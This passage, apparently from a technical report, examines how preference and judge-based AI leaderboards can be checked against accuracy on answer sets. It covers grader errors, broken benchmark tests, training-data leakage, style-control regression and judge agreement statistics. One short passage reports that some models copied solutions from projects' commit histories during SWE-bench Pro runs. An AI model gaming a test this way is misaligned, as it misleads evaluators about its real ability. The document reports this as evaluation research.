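Frick and colleagues therefore sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a model and generally discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The lower limit also removes prompts on which a correct answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning, which a judge could reasonably reject. Remeli and Hardt found that 26–37% of their pairs were discriminative, depending on the benchmark. They kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, so that the accuracy ranking they were trying to match would be meaningful.

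Better models gradually push a benchmark out of the window. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models have nearly the same score and are close to the highest score that seems possible. They measure how tightly the top five models cluster with this index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

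The standard error is computed as if the benchmark had only √n questions instead of n, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 500 questions, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If the scores are 60% and 40%, the index is 0.16, which is low. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, and older ones were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation much, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

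This index matters most when comparing a preference ranking with an accuracy ranking. Two models that each solve half of the questions can't be ranked by accuracy, but if they solve different halves, every pair of answers is discriminative. A benchmark with closely matched scores in the middle of the range can still give a useful agreement rate.

Many familiar benchmarks are too easy for the leading models of late 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the strongest models score near the maximum on the knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither score. Even on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 88% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied's company blog post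 *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research published in October, still separates leading models. When its developers resampled the problems 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. Problems that none of the five could solve made up 39% of the benchmark. Two Qwen models that scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test were 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat.

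FrontierMath Erdős is at the opposite extreme from the saturated tests. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI counted only 17 of its problems as solved, whether by a human or a machine. Most attempts fail, so the benchmark provides few discriminative pairs. The right difficulty depends on the models being compared, so an anchor set for a ranking that runs from small open models to the leaders needs both easy and hard questions.

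### Choosing a grader

A string match is enough when the reference answer is a single number or name, but it would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions avoids this. Code needs a test suite, because two correct programs may share almost no lines. For most other free-form answers, the practical choice is to grade with a language model that is given the reference answer.

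Models grade answers much more accurately when they see a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared several graders with a rule-based check on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. When leading models graded answers to the converted MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

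A grader with a reference answer still has limits. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether it would mark a vague answer or a list of possible answers correct. Short factual questions also require a rule for when a model declines to answer. Claude models gave no answer to 36–62% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of this kind, and Remeli and Hardt removed every pair that contained a non-answer. Otherwise, the agreement rate would have depended on whether the judge prefers an admission of ignorance to a wrong answer, which is a reasonable but separate question.

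### How grading errors change the result

Suppose the judge prefers the correct answer in a share p of discriminative pairs, and the grader has reversed the labels in a share e of them. If the reversals are unrelated to the judge's choices:

observed agreement = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.05, the observed agreement rate is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. The 0.01 comes from pairs in which the judge and the grader are both wrong. Grader errors also shrink differences between agreement rates, multiplying them by 1 − 2e. If a correction raised the true rate from 0.74 to 0.80, the observed rate would rise from 0.716 to 0.77, or by 5.4 percentage points instead of 6.

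The grader reverses a pair's label only if it misgrades both answers. More often, it misgrades one, which can make a pair look discriminative when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs are discriminative and the grader misgrades 5% of answers at random. It will label about 27 of the 30 pairs correctly, but it will also add nearly seven spurious pairs, about a fifth of all the labelled pairs. If the judge's choice matches the label in half of the spurious pairs, a true agreement rate of 0.80 will appear as 0.74. Reversing 10% of the pair labels would lower the rate by the same amount.

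All of this assumes that the judge and grader make unrelated mistakes. If they make the same ones, the observed agreement overstates the judge's accuracy instead of understating it. Suppose the judge chooses correctly in 80 of 100 pairs and the grader reverses five labels, all on pairs the judge also got wrong. The grader then marks those five wrong choices as correct, and the observed agreement is 0.85, compared with an expected 0.77 if the five reversals were random.

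A language model used as a grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more closely related when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the high-accuracy judges from leading developers. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found related errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge.

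Agreement between two model graders is weaker confirmation than it seems, especially if neither has a reference answer, as in Jung and colleagues' study. A grader without a reference has much the same task as the judge, so a confident but wrong derivation may mislead both. A reference answer from outside the models removes much of this risk.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For an anchor set, this means marking a random sample of pairs by hand. Checking only the pairs on which the judge and grader disagree would miss those where they agree but are both wrong.

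### Broken tests and wrong references

Audits in 2026 found more errors in answer keys and tests than many users had assumed. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, a model must fix a problem in the code and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

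In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. One set of tests imported get_annotation, a function the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. OpenAI chose tasks that were already causing trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, not all of which were audited.

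OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers reviewing the tasks separately found 249 (34.1%). A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported that an independent audit of the full set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

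Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. For an anchor set, this fault is at least as serious as excessive strictness. If a strict test rejects both answers, the pair drops out. But a weak test can label an incomplete program as correct and make a judge who spotted the omission look wrong.

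Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which followed on 12 June. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 of them and removed 12, leaving 338. Digital Applied reported that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Flawed questions can lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the order much. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the labels on individual pairs are correct, and an agreement rate depends on those labels.

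### Leaked questions and answers

The questions may also have been in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. While working on one task, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not mention. A model that did not recall the parameter could write an equally good solution and fail. The two answers would then appear to differ in quality when the only difference was whether the model had recalled the parameter's name.

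Models can also find answers during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

If the questions and tests are sound, leaked questions do less harm to an anchor set than to an ordinary benchmark. A model that has memorised the answer to a mathematics problem still answers correctly, and a good judge should prefer that answer to a wrong one. The label on the pair is therefore right, although the accuracy ranking may overstate the model's ability.

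A leak to the judge is more of a problem. If the judge has memorised the reference answer, it will recognise correct answers more reliably than it would on a new question, and may rely less on length and formatting. The agreement rate will then be too high, and style will seem to matter less than it does. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the judge's agreement rate on old questions with its rate on questions of similar difficulty whose answers appeared only after its training data ended. Epoch AI publishes the dates needed for such a comparison on FrontierMath Erdős. As of 29 October 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

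## Building answer pairs and measuring agreement

An evaluator has every model answer every prompt and grades the answers. The evaluator then pairs answers to the same prompt, sorts the pairs by correctness and style, and asks voters or a judge to choose one answer from each pair without seeing the grades. A regression on these choices with style terms gives each model a corrected score, and a second regression without them gives a raw score. The evaluator compares both scores with the models' accuracy.

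### Collecting answers and choices

Models should answer under the same conditions as on the leaderboard whose style correction is being tested, with the same system prompt and no extra instructions about length. Asking them to end with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is" makes grading easier and changes the rest of the answer little. But if the grader misses a bolded 42 after that phrase, it will mark correct answers wrong because of their formatting, and style will appear to correlate with errors. Counting the answers the grader couldn't parse for each model helps catch this. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose answers they could parse more than 90% of the time.

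With one answer from each of 12 models, a prompt gives 66 possible pairs. Remeli and Hardt sampled pairs at random or used all of them, depending on the benchmark. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does, requires fewer comparisons, but the ranking then depends on the opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared such rankings with the ranking from all pairs, using a Qwen3 model as the judge. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.965 with GPT-4.5 as the opponent and 0.835 with GPT-4.1 Nano. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a style correction.

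The order of the two answers must be unrelated to their style. If the longer answer appeared on the left more often, a preference for the left would look like a preference for length. A model judge can see each pair in both orders, as in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena described in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). People would remember the answers, so it is better to show them each pair once, with the answers in random order.

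Voters and judges shouldn't see the grades, because grades influence choices. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with wrong scores 11.4% of the time at baseline and 18.7% when the prompt included those scores and related information. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which describes a model for ordering products in shop searches, gives a good example of blind collection. To check a set of preference labels, the model's developers showed Claude Opus 5 only the search query and two product descriptions, in random order. Claude Opus 5 had to commit to all its choices before anyone revealed the labels.

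A test of a published preference score should give judges the same instructions that produced the score, since a judge asked about correctness may pay less attention to style. Remeli and Hardt asked their judges which answer they were more confident was correct. That suits a study of whether comparisons can recover accuracy, but Arena's voters pick the answer they think is better.

Evaluators also need a rule for ties. Ties, including votes of "both bad", made up 27.5% of the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed. Suppose voters choose the correct answer in 70 of 100 discriminative pairs, choose the wrong one in 15 and declare a tie in 15. The agreement rate is 70% if ties count as failures, 77.5% if each counts as half a success and 82% if the evaluator drops them. Any of these rules is defensible, but evaluators must apply the same one to the raw and corrected results.

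### What each kind of pair tests

If the longer answer is correct in every discriminative pair, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a perfect agreement rate. So in addition to sorting pairs into discriminative and non-discriminative ones, the evaluator records which answer in each pair has more of the style feature in question.

| Pair | What the choices test |
|---|---|
| One correct, and it is the more styled answer | Little by themselves, since correctness and style favour the same answer |
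| One correct, and it is the plainer answer | Whether a preference for style outweighs correctness |
| One correct, similar style | How well voters or judges recognise correct answers without help from style |
| Both correct | Preference for style, clarity and explanation when the results are equally good |
| Both wrong | Preference for style, and perhaps for the answer that came closer |
| One answer in two styles | The effect of style when the content is the same |

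Non-discriminative pairs, in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, are usually the majority. In Jung and colleagues' graded mathematics prompts, both answers were correct in 67% of pairs and both wrong in about 10%. These pairs can't contribute to the agreement rate, but they affect the models' scores because the regression counts a win between two correct answers like any other win.

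A choice between the answers in such a pair may reflect more than style. Two correct solutions to a geometry problem may differ in whether a student could follow them, and one wrong solution may contain a slip in the last line while the other misreads the question. Restyled copies of one answer, as in Xu and colleagues' paired design, control for these differences better. A script can remove headings, bold type and bullet marks without changing a word. Changing the length requires rewriting, so the grader should check both versions again to confirm that the result is the same.

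Remeli and Hardt altered answers in a similar way to study "echo", where a model goes on repeating text after its final answer. They took pairs in which neither answer echoed and appended three repetitions of the question and answer to one of them. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally preferred answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the repetitions and rose to 81% when B had them. The repetition itself therefore changed the judge's choices, but most readers would consider it a defect rather than a harmless difference in style. A test of a style correction should use a change that the correction covers, such as extra headings.

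A control can also be too strong to give a useful coefficient. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it chose the version with Markdown formatting every time. A win rate of 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds, so the data put no upper limit on the coefficient. Smaller differences in style, such as two headings instead of ten, make the coefficient easier to estimate.

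### A worked example

In this invented example, voters judge 300 discriminative pairs, each with a styled answer and a plain one that is clearly shorter and less heavily formatted. The styled answer is correct in 240 pairs, and voters choose it in 85% of those. The plain answer is correct in the other 60, and voters choose it in 60% of those.

| | Pairs | Styled answer wins | Plain answer wins | Correct answer wins |
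|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styled answer correct | 240 | 204 | 36 | 204 |
| Plain answer correct | 60 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 300 | 228 | 72 | 240 |

The agreement rate is 240/300, or 80%. The two rows show that voters recognise correct answers less reliably when the answers are plain, a difference that is not visible in the overall rate.

To separate the two influences, we add a term for correctness to the regression:

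log-odds that the first answer wins = γz + βc

Here z is +1 if the first answer is the styled one and −1 if it is the plain one, while c is +1 if the first answer is the correct one and −1 if it is the wrong one. Suppose one model wrote all the answers, so the model scores cancel out. Putting the styled answer first in each pair gives two equations:

styled answer correct: γ + β = ln(204/36) = 1.73

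plain answer correct: γ − β = ln(24/36) = −0.41

Half their sum is the style coefficient γ, 0.66, and their difference gives the correctness coefficient β, 1.07. Because z runs from −1 to +1, γ is half the difference in log-odds between putting the styled answer first and putting the plain one first. So if the two answers are equally correct, the styled one should win about 66% of the time.

A regression like Arena's does not include correctness as a variable. If the styled answer won 228 of 300 pairs, or 76%, the regression would estimate a style coefficient of ln(228/72), or 1.15. This is 0.49, or 85 Elo points, higher than 0.66 because the styled answers won partly by being correct more often, and the regression attributes all of their advantage to styling. A correction based on 1.15 would deduct 200 points for styling, when the voters' taste for it accounts for only 115.

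To check this result, the evaluator could remove the styling from 300 of the answers and have voters compare each plain copy with its original. If the true coefficient is 0.66, the styled versions should win about 66% of these comparisons, and if it is 1.15, they should win 76%. With 300 pairs, the 95% interval is about ±5 points, which is narrow enough to tell the two coefficients apart.

The estimate of 0.66 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.98, and about two-thirds of the variance comes from the 60 pairs in which the plain answer is correct. Collecting more of these pairs is the quickest way to make the estimate more precise, but it also changes the agreement rate. With 150 pairs of each kind and the same voters, the rate would be 72.5% instead of 80%. An evaluator who collects extra pairs of one kind should therefore weight them back to their original share before reporting the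 agreement rate.

### Why the coefficient changes even without confounding

We can't attribute the whole change from 0.66 to 1.15 to the link between style and correctness, because in logistic regression, leaving out one variable can change another's coefficient even when the two are unrelated.

Suppose the styled answer is correct in 150 of the 300 pairs and the plain answer in the other 150, so that style and correctness are unrelated. As before, voters choose the styled answer in 85% of pairs when it is correct and in 40% when it is wrong. With correctness in the regression, the style coefficient γ is still 0.66. The styled answer wins 62.5% of all pairs, so without correctness in the regression the coefficient is ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. It is 0.15 lower even though none of the effect of correctness has been attributed to style.

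The results differ because one calculation takes the log-odds before averaging and the other takes them after. The log-odds for 85% and 40% are 1.73 and −0.41, which average 0.66. If we average the percentages first and then take the log-odds, we get 0.51. Log-odds grow faster as a probability approaches 100%, so the 85% counts for more in the first calculation than in the second.

Statisticians call this noncollapsibility, and its effect can be very large. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes an invented randomised trial in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. The patients differ greatly in another characteristic that affects the outcome but is unrelated to who gets the treatment. When the analysis leaves this characteristic out, the odds ratio drops to about 1.6. Both numbers are correct, because 10 is the odds ratio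 among patients with the same value of the characteristic and 1.6 is the odds ratio between the two groups as a whole.

Medical researchers commonly suspect confounding if adding a variable to a model changes a coefficient by more than 10%. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, simulated 1,372 scenarios and showed that this change can overstate or understate the real confounding. They recommend reweighting the data so that the added variable is unrelated to the one whose effect is being estimated, then comparing the reweighted coefficient with the unadjusted one.

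In the worked example, each pair with a correct styled answer would get a weight of 0.625 and each pair with a correct plain answer a weight of 2.5, so that each group counts as 150 pairs. The weighted coefficient is 0.51. In the change from 0.66 to 1.15, noncollapsibility therefore lowers the coefficient by 0.15 and confounding raises it by 0.64, or about 110 Elo points. The simple difference of 85 points understates how much of the effect of correctness the regression attributes to style.

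The same is true of model scores. Adding style terms that help predict votes tends to widen the gaps between models' scores, even if all the models write in the same style on average. A wider gap between two models after style correction therefore does not by itself show that style had been hiding a difference in quality. Changes in rank are safer evidence, because widening all the gaps by the same factor does not change the models' order.

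### Fitting the raw and corrected scores

An evaluator can fit the style coefficients to the choices on the checkable tasks or take them from the leaderboard. Fitting them tests the correction method. Testing the correction that the leaderboard actually applies requires keeping its published coefficients fixed and estimating only the model scores. The two tests can give different results, since voters may care less about bullet points in a mathematics answer than in travel advice. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind Arena's leaderboard, fits the scores and gives extra weight to models with fewer comparisons.

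The report should include the raw score as well as the corrected one. If the corrected ranking has a tau of 0.85 against accuracy and the raw ranking has 0.91, the correction reduced agreement. Both scores must also come from the same choices, models and scoring method. Remeli and Hardt tried four scoring methods without any style correction. On their MMLU-Pro questions, tau was 0.82 for plain win rates and 0.88 for the Bradley–Terry model. On GPQA Diamond, it was 0.82 for Bradley–Terry and 0.91 for TrueSkill, a rating system that updates after each contest. If an evaluator compared a style-corrected Bradley–Terry score with an uncorrected win rate, part of any improvement might come from the Bradley–Terry model rather than the style correction.

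If someone tries LMSYS's three versions of style control and reports whichever agrees best with accuracy on an anchor set, the reported agreement will be somewhat too high, because the choice depends partly on chance variation in the set. Choosing the correction on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other avoids this problem.

### Three measures of agreement

The agreement rate, the share of discriminative pairs in which the correct answer wins, is calculated from individual choices. A style correction changes the models' scores but not the votes, so the agreement rate of human voters stays the same, and only the comparison of rankings can test the correction. The rate can change for a judge that gives probabilities, because the evaluator can subtract the effect of style from the log-odds of each choice. Suppose the judge gives a long, wrong answer a 60% chance of being better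 than a short, correct one, which is log-odds of 0.41. If length contributes 0.66 to the log-odds, the corrected value is −0.25, and the wrong answer's chance falls to 44%, so the judge now agrees with the grader on this pair.

Kendall's tau compares the order of the models by preference score with their order by accuracy:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if two neighbouring models swap places and one pair moves from C to D, tau falls by 2/66, or 0.03. Remeli and Hardt ranked 12 models on MMLU-Pro questions, so the gap between their tau values of 0.88 and 0.82 amounts to two pairs of models. A swap changes tau by 0.04 with ten models and by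 only 0.006 with 27.

Tau doesn't depend on where in the ranking the disagreements are. Remeli and Hardt point out that among ten models, dropping the best model to sixth place has the same effect as swapping five separate pairs of neighbours. In both cases D is 5 and tau is 0.78. The Spearman correlation gives more weight to large displacements, so it is 0.82 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is what most readers of a leaderboard look at, so a published test should also list the models that moved.

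Score correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' preference scores and their accuracies:

r = covariance of scores and accuracies / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of accuracies)

Pearson's r takes the size of the gaps between models into account. If two models with nearly the same accuracy swap places, r hardly changes, while Kendall's tau falls as much as it would for a swap between very different models. But a single model that is far worse than the rest can produce a high r almost on its own, which is easy to spot in a plot of scores against accuracies.

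### How precise the results are

About 493 of Jung and colleagues' 2,143 graded pairs were discriminative. At the 74% agreement rate they found for voters, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/493), or 0.020, so the 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points (1.96 standard errors). Narrowing it to ±2 points would require around 1,850 discriminative pairs, or about 8,000 graded pairs if the same share were discriminative.

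This formula is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%. In the ShopRanker check, Claude Opus 5 agreed with 43 of 45 labels, or 95.6%. The formula gives an interval of 89.5% to 101.6%, but agreement can't exceed 100%. The developers instead used the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, and got 85.2% to 98.8%.

Two agreement rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a correction changes a judge's preferred answer in 35 of 493 discriminative pairs, each from a different prompt. The judge switches to the correct answer in 25 pairs and away from it in ten, so the agreement rate rises by three points. The intervals for the rates before and after the correction, each ±4 points, overlap heavily. But the other 458 choices don't change, so their variation cancels out when the rates are subtracted. The interval around the three-point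 rise is about ±2.3 points, which excludes zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends intervals on differences for this reason.

All these formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt usually aren't. Remeli and Hardt's 30,000 comparisons on MMLU-Pro came from 492 questions, or about 61 comparisons per question. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, several models will give it and the judge may wrongly prefer it each time. Even a correlation of 0.05 between choices on the same question would make the 30,000 comparisons equivalent to 30,000 / (1 + 60 × 0.05) = 7,500 independent ones, and double the width of the intervals.

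Resampling by prompt accounts for this. For MMLU-Pro, each repetition draws 492 questions at random with replacement and keeps every pair that belongs to each drawn question. It then recomputes the accuracies, refits the raw and corrected scores, and records both taus and their difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval for the effect of the correction. Near-duplicates, such as the 205 versions of the strawberry question, should be drawn or left out together.

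If each model answers a prompt several times, the repeated answers should also stay together when prompts are resampled, because more answers to the same question don't make up for having few questions. Based on simulations, Arawjo also warns against resampling sets of fewer than 100 items, where the intervals are often unreliable. An anchor set with 40 prompts is below that threshold even if it has thousands of answer pairs. Resampling prompts keeps the models fixed, so the interval applies only to those models and not to any added to the leaderboard later.

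### Why very unequal models make agreement easy

A correlation may be high only because the models differ widely in ability. In the invented example below, four models have preference scores on the same scale as accuracy, and style shifts these scores by +5, −3, +2 and −6 points.

| | Accuracies | Preference scores | Kendall's tau | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal models | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 25, 37, 62, 74 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
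| Similar models | 74, 76, 78, 80 | 79, 73, 80, 74 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

The bias is equally large in both rows. When the models are 20 points apart, it can't change their order, and a perfect correction would leave tau at 1. An evaluator who tested only this pool might conclude that style doesn't matter or that the correction is useless. Among the similar models, the same bias lowers tau to 0, and a perfect correction would raise it to 1.

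MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark with a language-model judge, showed a similar pattern. LMSYS compared it with Chatbot Arena on 20 models, from GPT-4 Turbo down to much weaker open models such as Vicuna-33B, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.91. But MT-Bench's 95% confidence intervals were so wide that they separated only 22.6% of the model pairs, so the benchmark could be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones but not most models of similar strength.

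The agreement rate has the same weakness. Suppose model A is correct 90% of the time and model B 30% of the time, with independent errors. A's answer is then the correct one in 95% of their discriminative pairs. A judge that recognised A's writing style and always chose its answer would reach 95% agreement without checking any results. For models with accuracies of 80% and 75%, the same strategy would reach only 57%.

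It is therefore useful to report results separately for similar models, such as all pairs whose accuracies are within ten percentage points of each other. However, the accuracy ranking is least certain for these models. If two models score 80% and 82% on 500 questions and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5 points, so the measured order may be wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Remeli and Hardt initially left out closely matched models. Restoring them increased the number of models from 27 to 41 and reduced tau from 0.85 to 0.82.

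LMSYS used a rule that keeps close models in the comparison but counts only the pairs that the reference ranking separates with confidence. A pair scores +1 if the tested ranking has the two models in the same order with confidence, −1 if it has them in the reverse order with confidence, and 0 if it can't separate them. MT-Bench scored 26% on this measure, far below its Spearman correlation. With accuracy as the reference, the same rule would give a correction no credit for reordering models whose accuracies can't be separated with confidence.

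## Results when language models are the judges

Remeli and Hardt tested whether scores from judges that choose between answers without seeing the reference rank models by accuracy, and whether a style correction improves that ranking. They used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA Diamond (science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and 17 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They ranked between 10 and 27 models, depending on the benchmark.

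Remeli and Hardt used five judges, which were OpenAI's reasoning model o3, its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft's Phi-4, and Google's Gemma 3 27B. For each judge, they turned the choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the accuracy of the models being judged. The table gives Kendall's tau before any style correction.

| Benchmark | Models | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
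|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Agreement is high for the OpenAI judges. With gpt-oss-20b, the main judge in the paper, the preference ranking reversed 4 of 66 model pairs on MMLU-Pro, 4 of 45 on GPQA Diamond, 26 of 351 on GSM8K and 6 of 78 on BIG-Bench Hard.

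SimpleQA is the exception, with 12 of 55 model pairs reversed. The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 across the five benchmarks, but with 12 reversals among 11 models, the correlation for SimpleQA cannot exceed 0.87, so the reported figure holds for only four of the benchmarks. In their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt give a tau above 0.79, but this is an average over all five benchmarks, so the weak SimpleQA result is not visible there either.

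### Judges that don't know the answers

SimpleQA is hard for most of these judges. When they answered the questions themselves, o3 got 59.3% right, but Gemma 3 got 9.6%, gpt-oss-120b 8.8%, gpt-oss-20b 4.9% and Phi-4 4.5%. gpt-oss-20b therefore couldn't check most of the answers it judged, but it still put 43 of the 55 model pairs in the right order.

Remeli and Hardt compared this with a simpler method, in which the judge marks one answer at a time as correct or incorrect, again without a reference. On SimpleQA, the simpler method lowered tau from 0.56 to 0.24 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.16 to −0.48 for Phi-4. Phi-4 marked 77% of the non-answers as incorrect, which penalised models that declined to answer. But for Gemma 3, marking single answers worked better than comparing them (0.67 against 0.24). It marked 91% of the attempted answers as correct, and the few it rejected came mostly from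 the weakest models. Across all five benchmarks, the two methods were about equally good for the three OpenAI judges, so the main advantage of comparisons is that they fail less badly when the questions are too hard for the judge.

The success of gpt-oss-20b raises a problem for style correction. If a judge can't check the facts, it must rely on something else to rank the models accurately, perhaps how plausible or well organised the answers are. Some of that may be style, and correcting for it could make the ranking less accurate.

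### What the style correction changed

Remeli and Hardt added LMSYS's four style terms to the Bradley–Terry regression. In separate runs they also added a term for self-preference, which records whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The rankings hardly changed. Agreement with accuracy improved somewhat on MMLU-Pro with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, and the gains with other judges were similarly small. They concluded that the judges may well be biased, but that this has little effect on the order of the models.

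The correction had little room to improve the results. On MMLU-Pro, even a perfect correction could have fixed only four reversed pairs. SimpleQA had the most room for improvement, but the errors there probably occurred because the judge lacked the relevant facts, which adjusting for bullet points can't fix. The result is good evidence that the correction does no great harm on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it removes the right amount of style effect, since a wrong coefficient can also leave the order unchanged.

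Remeli and Hardt found the small effect surprising, because almost 58% of their pairs were non-discriminative, and in those pairs the judge has to choose by something other than correctness. But style can influence most of the choices without changing the ranking. Suppose model B writes more elaborately than model A, and the judge picks the correct answer in 90% of discriminative pairs, whatever the style, and B's answer in 60% of the rest.

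| Accuracy of A and B | Only A correct | Only B correct | Both correct or both wrong | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 32% | 12% | 56% | 28.8 + 1.2 + 22.4 = 52.4% |
| 72% and 68% | 23.0% | 19.0% | 57.9% | 20.7 + 1.9 + 23.2 = 45.8% |

As in the earlier example of unequal and similar models, the same taste changes the ranking only when the models are close. A has enough extra correct answers to outweigh that taste in the first row, but not in the second.

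### Ranking models by equally correct answers

Remeli and Hardt also fitted the scores to non-discriminative pairs alone, in which both answers were right or both were wrong. More accurate models still tended to win. With gpt-oss-20b, the average tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, and the score correlation from 0.88 to 0.80. If judges chose between equally correct answers by irrelevant features, we would expect the ranking to have little to do with accuracy.

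Remeli and Hardt then did the reverse and kept only discriminative pairs. This reduced the share of reversed model pairs from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, so non-discriminative pairs do add some error to the full ranking. Agreement did not improve on SimpleQA or GPQA Diamond, and they suspect this is because only about 3,100 and 2,000 pairs remained. An evaluator can use this filter only after grading the answers, so it can't replace a style correction on a live leaderboard.

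Echo, or repetition after the final answer, partly explains the surprising 0.68. Remeli and Hardt used gpt-oss-120b to detect echo and found it in 65% of the answers to BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Answers with echo were less often correct and less often preferred (both correlations were about −0.5). In nearly half of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one answer had echo.

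Such a correlation could arise because the judge noticed the mistakes and not the repetition, so Remeli and Hardt appended repetitions to clean answers in the experiment described earlier. Across 500 pairs, the judge chose answer A 52 percentage points less often when A had the repetitions than when B had them (95% interval 46 to 57).

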